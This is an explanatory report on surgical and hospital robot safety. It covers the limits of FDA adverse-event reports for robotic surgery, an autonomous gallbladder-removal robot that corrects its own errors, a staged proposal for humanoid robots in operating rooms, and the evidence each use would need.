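The FDA's MAUDE database combines mandatory reports from manufacturers, distributors and hospitals with voluntary ones from clinicians and patients. In Alemzadeh and colleagues' data, manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and the rest were voluntary. A device's manufacturer therefore largely controls how its failures are described. Most reports of deaths gave little or no information about the cause.

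Nobody knows how many events go unreported. From 2004 to 2011, there were about 550 reports per 100,000 operations, or roughly 0.5%. Studies in which individual hospitals counted their own failures mostly found them in 1% to 5% of operations. The studies used different definitions, but the gap suggests that many harmless faults are never reported to the FDA.

Missing reports also distort how severe each type of fault appears. In the table, 24 of 536 system errors involved an injury or death. If staff reported every harmful error but only one in ten harmless ones, the true share would be about 0.5% instead of 4%. The shares in the table therefore can't show which fault is most dangerous when it occurs.

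Trends are just as uncertain. The annual number of reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, partly because surgeons used the robots more. In 2012 the manufacturer changed its reporting practices, and publicity and lawsuits probably led to further reports. The rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

Newer analyses have not solved these problems. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 and classifies 2,084 of them, or 46%, as harmful to patients. In the older data, injuries and deaths made up 14% of reports. The two percentages don't show whether surgery became more dangerous, because the studies sorted the reports differently. The newer set is also probably only a selection, since the older study counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone.

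For hip replacements, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021, including 304 hardware failures during the operation. Like the older figures, these counts show what people reported most, and calculating the risk would require the number of operations. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from 2026, still calls the 2000–2013 analysis the most comprehensive source on adverse events.

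Hospitals that record every operation can calculate risks, but only from small numbers of operations. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with a robot called Senhance, mostly in the console, monitor or camera. In one operation, the robot probably injured the patient's bladder, and the surgeons converted to open surgery. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a British series of spinal operations, reports that surgeons abandoned the robot or converted in 2 of 39 cases. The true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 17%.

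### A surgical robot that corrects itself

Autonomous surgery adds the possibility that the robot itself chooses the wrong movement. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on each of two tubes and cut both tubes. This takes 17 steps, including the movements back to the starting position.

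The system has two policies. Every three seconds, the upper policy takes in recent camera images and outputs an instruction for the next step, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The flag determines whether the lower policy receives the instruction or the correction. The lower policy then produces about two seconds of movement.

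Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the SRT-H team recorded some on purpose. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In the recovery demonstrations, the operator started with an instrument in the wrong place, as if a movement had just gone wrong, and then completed the step.

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new gallbladders without human corrections, but it made errors. Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show the clip applier aiming at both tubes at once, the clip applier overshooting, and the gripper missing the gallbladder. In each case the upper policy detected the error and corrected the movement.

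These corrections worked although the upper policy was often wrong about the details. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it set the flag correctly 95% of the time but chose the right correction, out of 18, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction usually does little harm if the gripper only moves a short way and the policy looks again three seconds later. But the robot can't undo a cut, so it would make sense to require a surgeon's confirmation, or much stronger evidence than for the other steps, before each of the two cuts.

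The perfect score is limited evidence of safety. By the formula from the previous section, eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The conditions were also easier than in a patient. The organs were outside the body, so there was no breathing movement or real bleeding, although the robot did well when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood. One robotic arm and a custom rack held the tissue in place. People loaded new clips and changed the tools while the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

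While collecting the training data, the researchers excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A surgeon can't exclude a patient once the operation has begun, so the robot would have to recognise unfamiliar anatomy and stop before the first clip. The eight operations tested a different ability, recovering from a badly aimed movement.

They also didn't test a human takeover. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and finish by hand, but that nobody had needed to. According to The Robot Report, the robot also accepts spoken commands and corrections. Speech suits a correction such as "a little to the left" but may be too slow for an emergency. If saying "stop" and the software's reaction together take a second, an instrument moving at 1 centimetre per second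 travels a centimetre in that time. A pedal would be faster, but only if the surgeon were still paying attention after dozens of operations without a problem.

### Humanoids in the operating room

Humanoid robots have not yet worked autonomously in operating rooms. Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, propose how they might start. Their argument is that many problems in surgery come from missing equipment, staff shortages and poor communication, and that a robot with a human shape could use the existing drawers, carts and touchscreens. It would first have to pass three kinds of test:

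1. In the laboratory, the robot has to master basic skills such as grasping and handing over objects.
2. It has to show that these skills carry over to new surroundings, for example in simulations, homes or care homes.
3. In a realistic operating room without a patient, testers score separately whether it understood an instruction and whether it carried it out.

The robot would start work in a hospital only after that, cleaning and preparing rooms between operations. If it met preset safety thresholds, it could take on some of the work of circulating nurses, who fetch supplies and adjust equipment, and scrub nurses, who hand sterile instruments to the surgeon. The plan excludes surgery itself until the robot has proved itself in all the earlier stages.

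Kernbach and colleagues also set requirements for handling failure. Staff must be able to override the robot immediately, and the robot must be able to return to a safe state or recover. It must also keep a log that others can audit, withstand fluids and electromagnetic interference, and have a fallback for a lost signal if it is remotely controlled. They accept that wheeled robots may be the better choice at first, since a two-legged robot that falls among cables and equipment could endanger the patient. Their plan depends on safety thresholds, but the paper's main text gives no figures for them.

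Starting with low-risk tasks is sensible, but some can fail without anyone noticing. If a humanoid misses a contaminated surface while cleaning, no alarm sounds, and the next patient may get an infection days later. The paper notes that even a small lapse in sterility can cause disproportionate harm. The first stage therefore needs an independent check of the result, such as a swab or an inspection by a person, and the hospital has to count the time this takes.

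The available results also fall well short of what a hospital would need. Kernbach and colleagues cite a rise in successful object placement from 32% to 71% as one of the gains from robot learning. If preparing a room meant placing 20 objects and each attempt had a 71% chance of success, the robot would get all 20 right in about one room in a thousand, and someone would have to correct an average of about six objects per room. Retries would help, but only if the robot noticed its errors. In another study, humanoids performing bag-and-mask ventilation delivered an acceptable volume of air up to 93.3% of the time, but people controlled them remotely throughout.

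The paper compares future supervision to anaesthesia, where one doctor oversees several operating rooms while nurse anaesthetists look after the patients. The comparison is weak for failures, because a nurse anaesthetist can keep a patient alive until the doctor arrives, whereas a humanoid that has stopped can't do anything. If one supervisor covers four rooms, and the robot in each needs help twice an hour for 5 minutes, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour and many requests will have to wait. A delay is acceptable when a robot is restocking a shelf. But if a robot freezes while holding the clamp the surgeon needs, someone in the room has to take over within seconds, so the hospital would still need a scrub nurse there.

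### What each use needs

The three uses need different kinds of stops and different helpers. Surgery has two rows because a fault in a remotely controlled robot is a different problem from a wrong decision by an autonomous one.

| Use | Response to a failure | Who takes over | Most important missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Park clear of beds, doors and lifts, and let staff remove urgent items | A porter or technician on call | Stops and minutes of staff time per 1,000 trips |
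| Remotely controlled surgery | Hold position, keep the camera on, and allow manual release | Bedside assistant, then a surgeon ready to convert | All faults per 1,000 operations, including harmless ones |
| Autonomous surgical steps | Correct small errors, but stop before a doubtful clip or cut | Surgeon at the console | Tests with bleeding, abnormal anatomy and forced takeovers |
| Humanoid assistants | Stay upright and away from the patient, and report unfinished or doubtful work | Nurse already in the room | Autonomous trials without patients, including deliberate faults |

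The evidence on delivery would be the easiest to collect. If staff have to rescue a robot on about 5% of trips, a hospital needs roughly 1,800 trips to measure that rate to within one percentage point. A fleet that makes 100 trips a day would reach that number in less than three weeks, but someone would also have to record who came to help and what work they had to leave.

Surgical harm is much rarer. At the reported rate of 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, researchers would need about 12,000 operations to see ten, more than most hospitals could provide alone in a reasonable time. Hospitals would have to pool their records and include the operations in which nothing went wrong. For humanoids, researchers could begin without patients by cutting the robot's connection or switching off a joint in a mock operating room, then measuring where it comes to rest and how long a nurse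 needs to take over.
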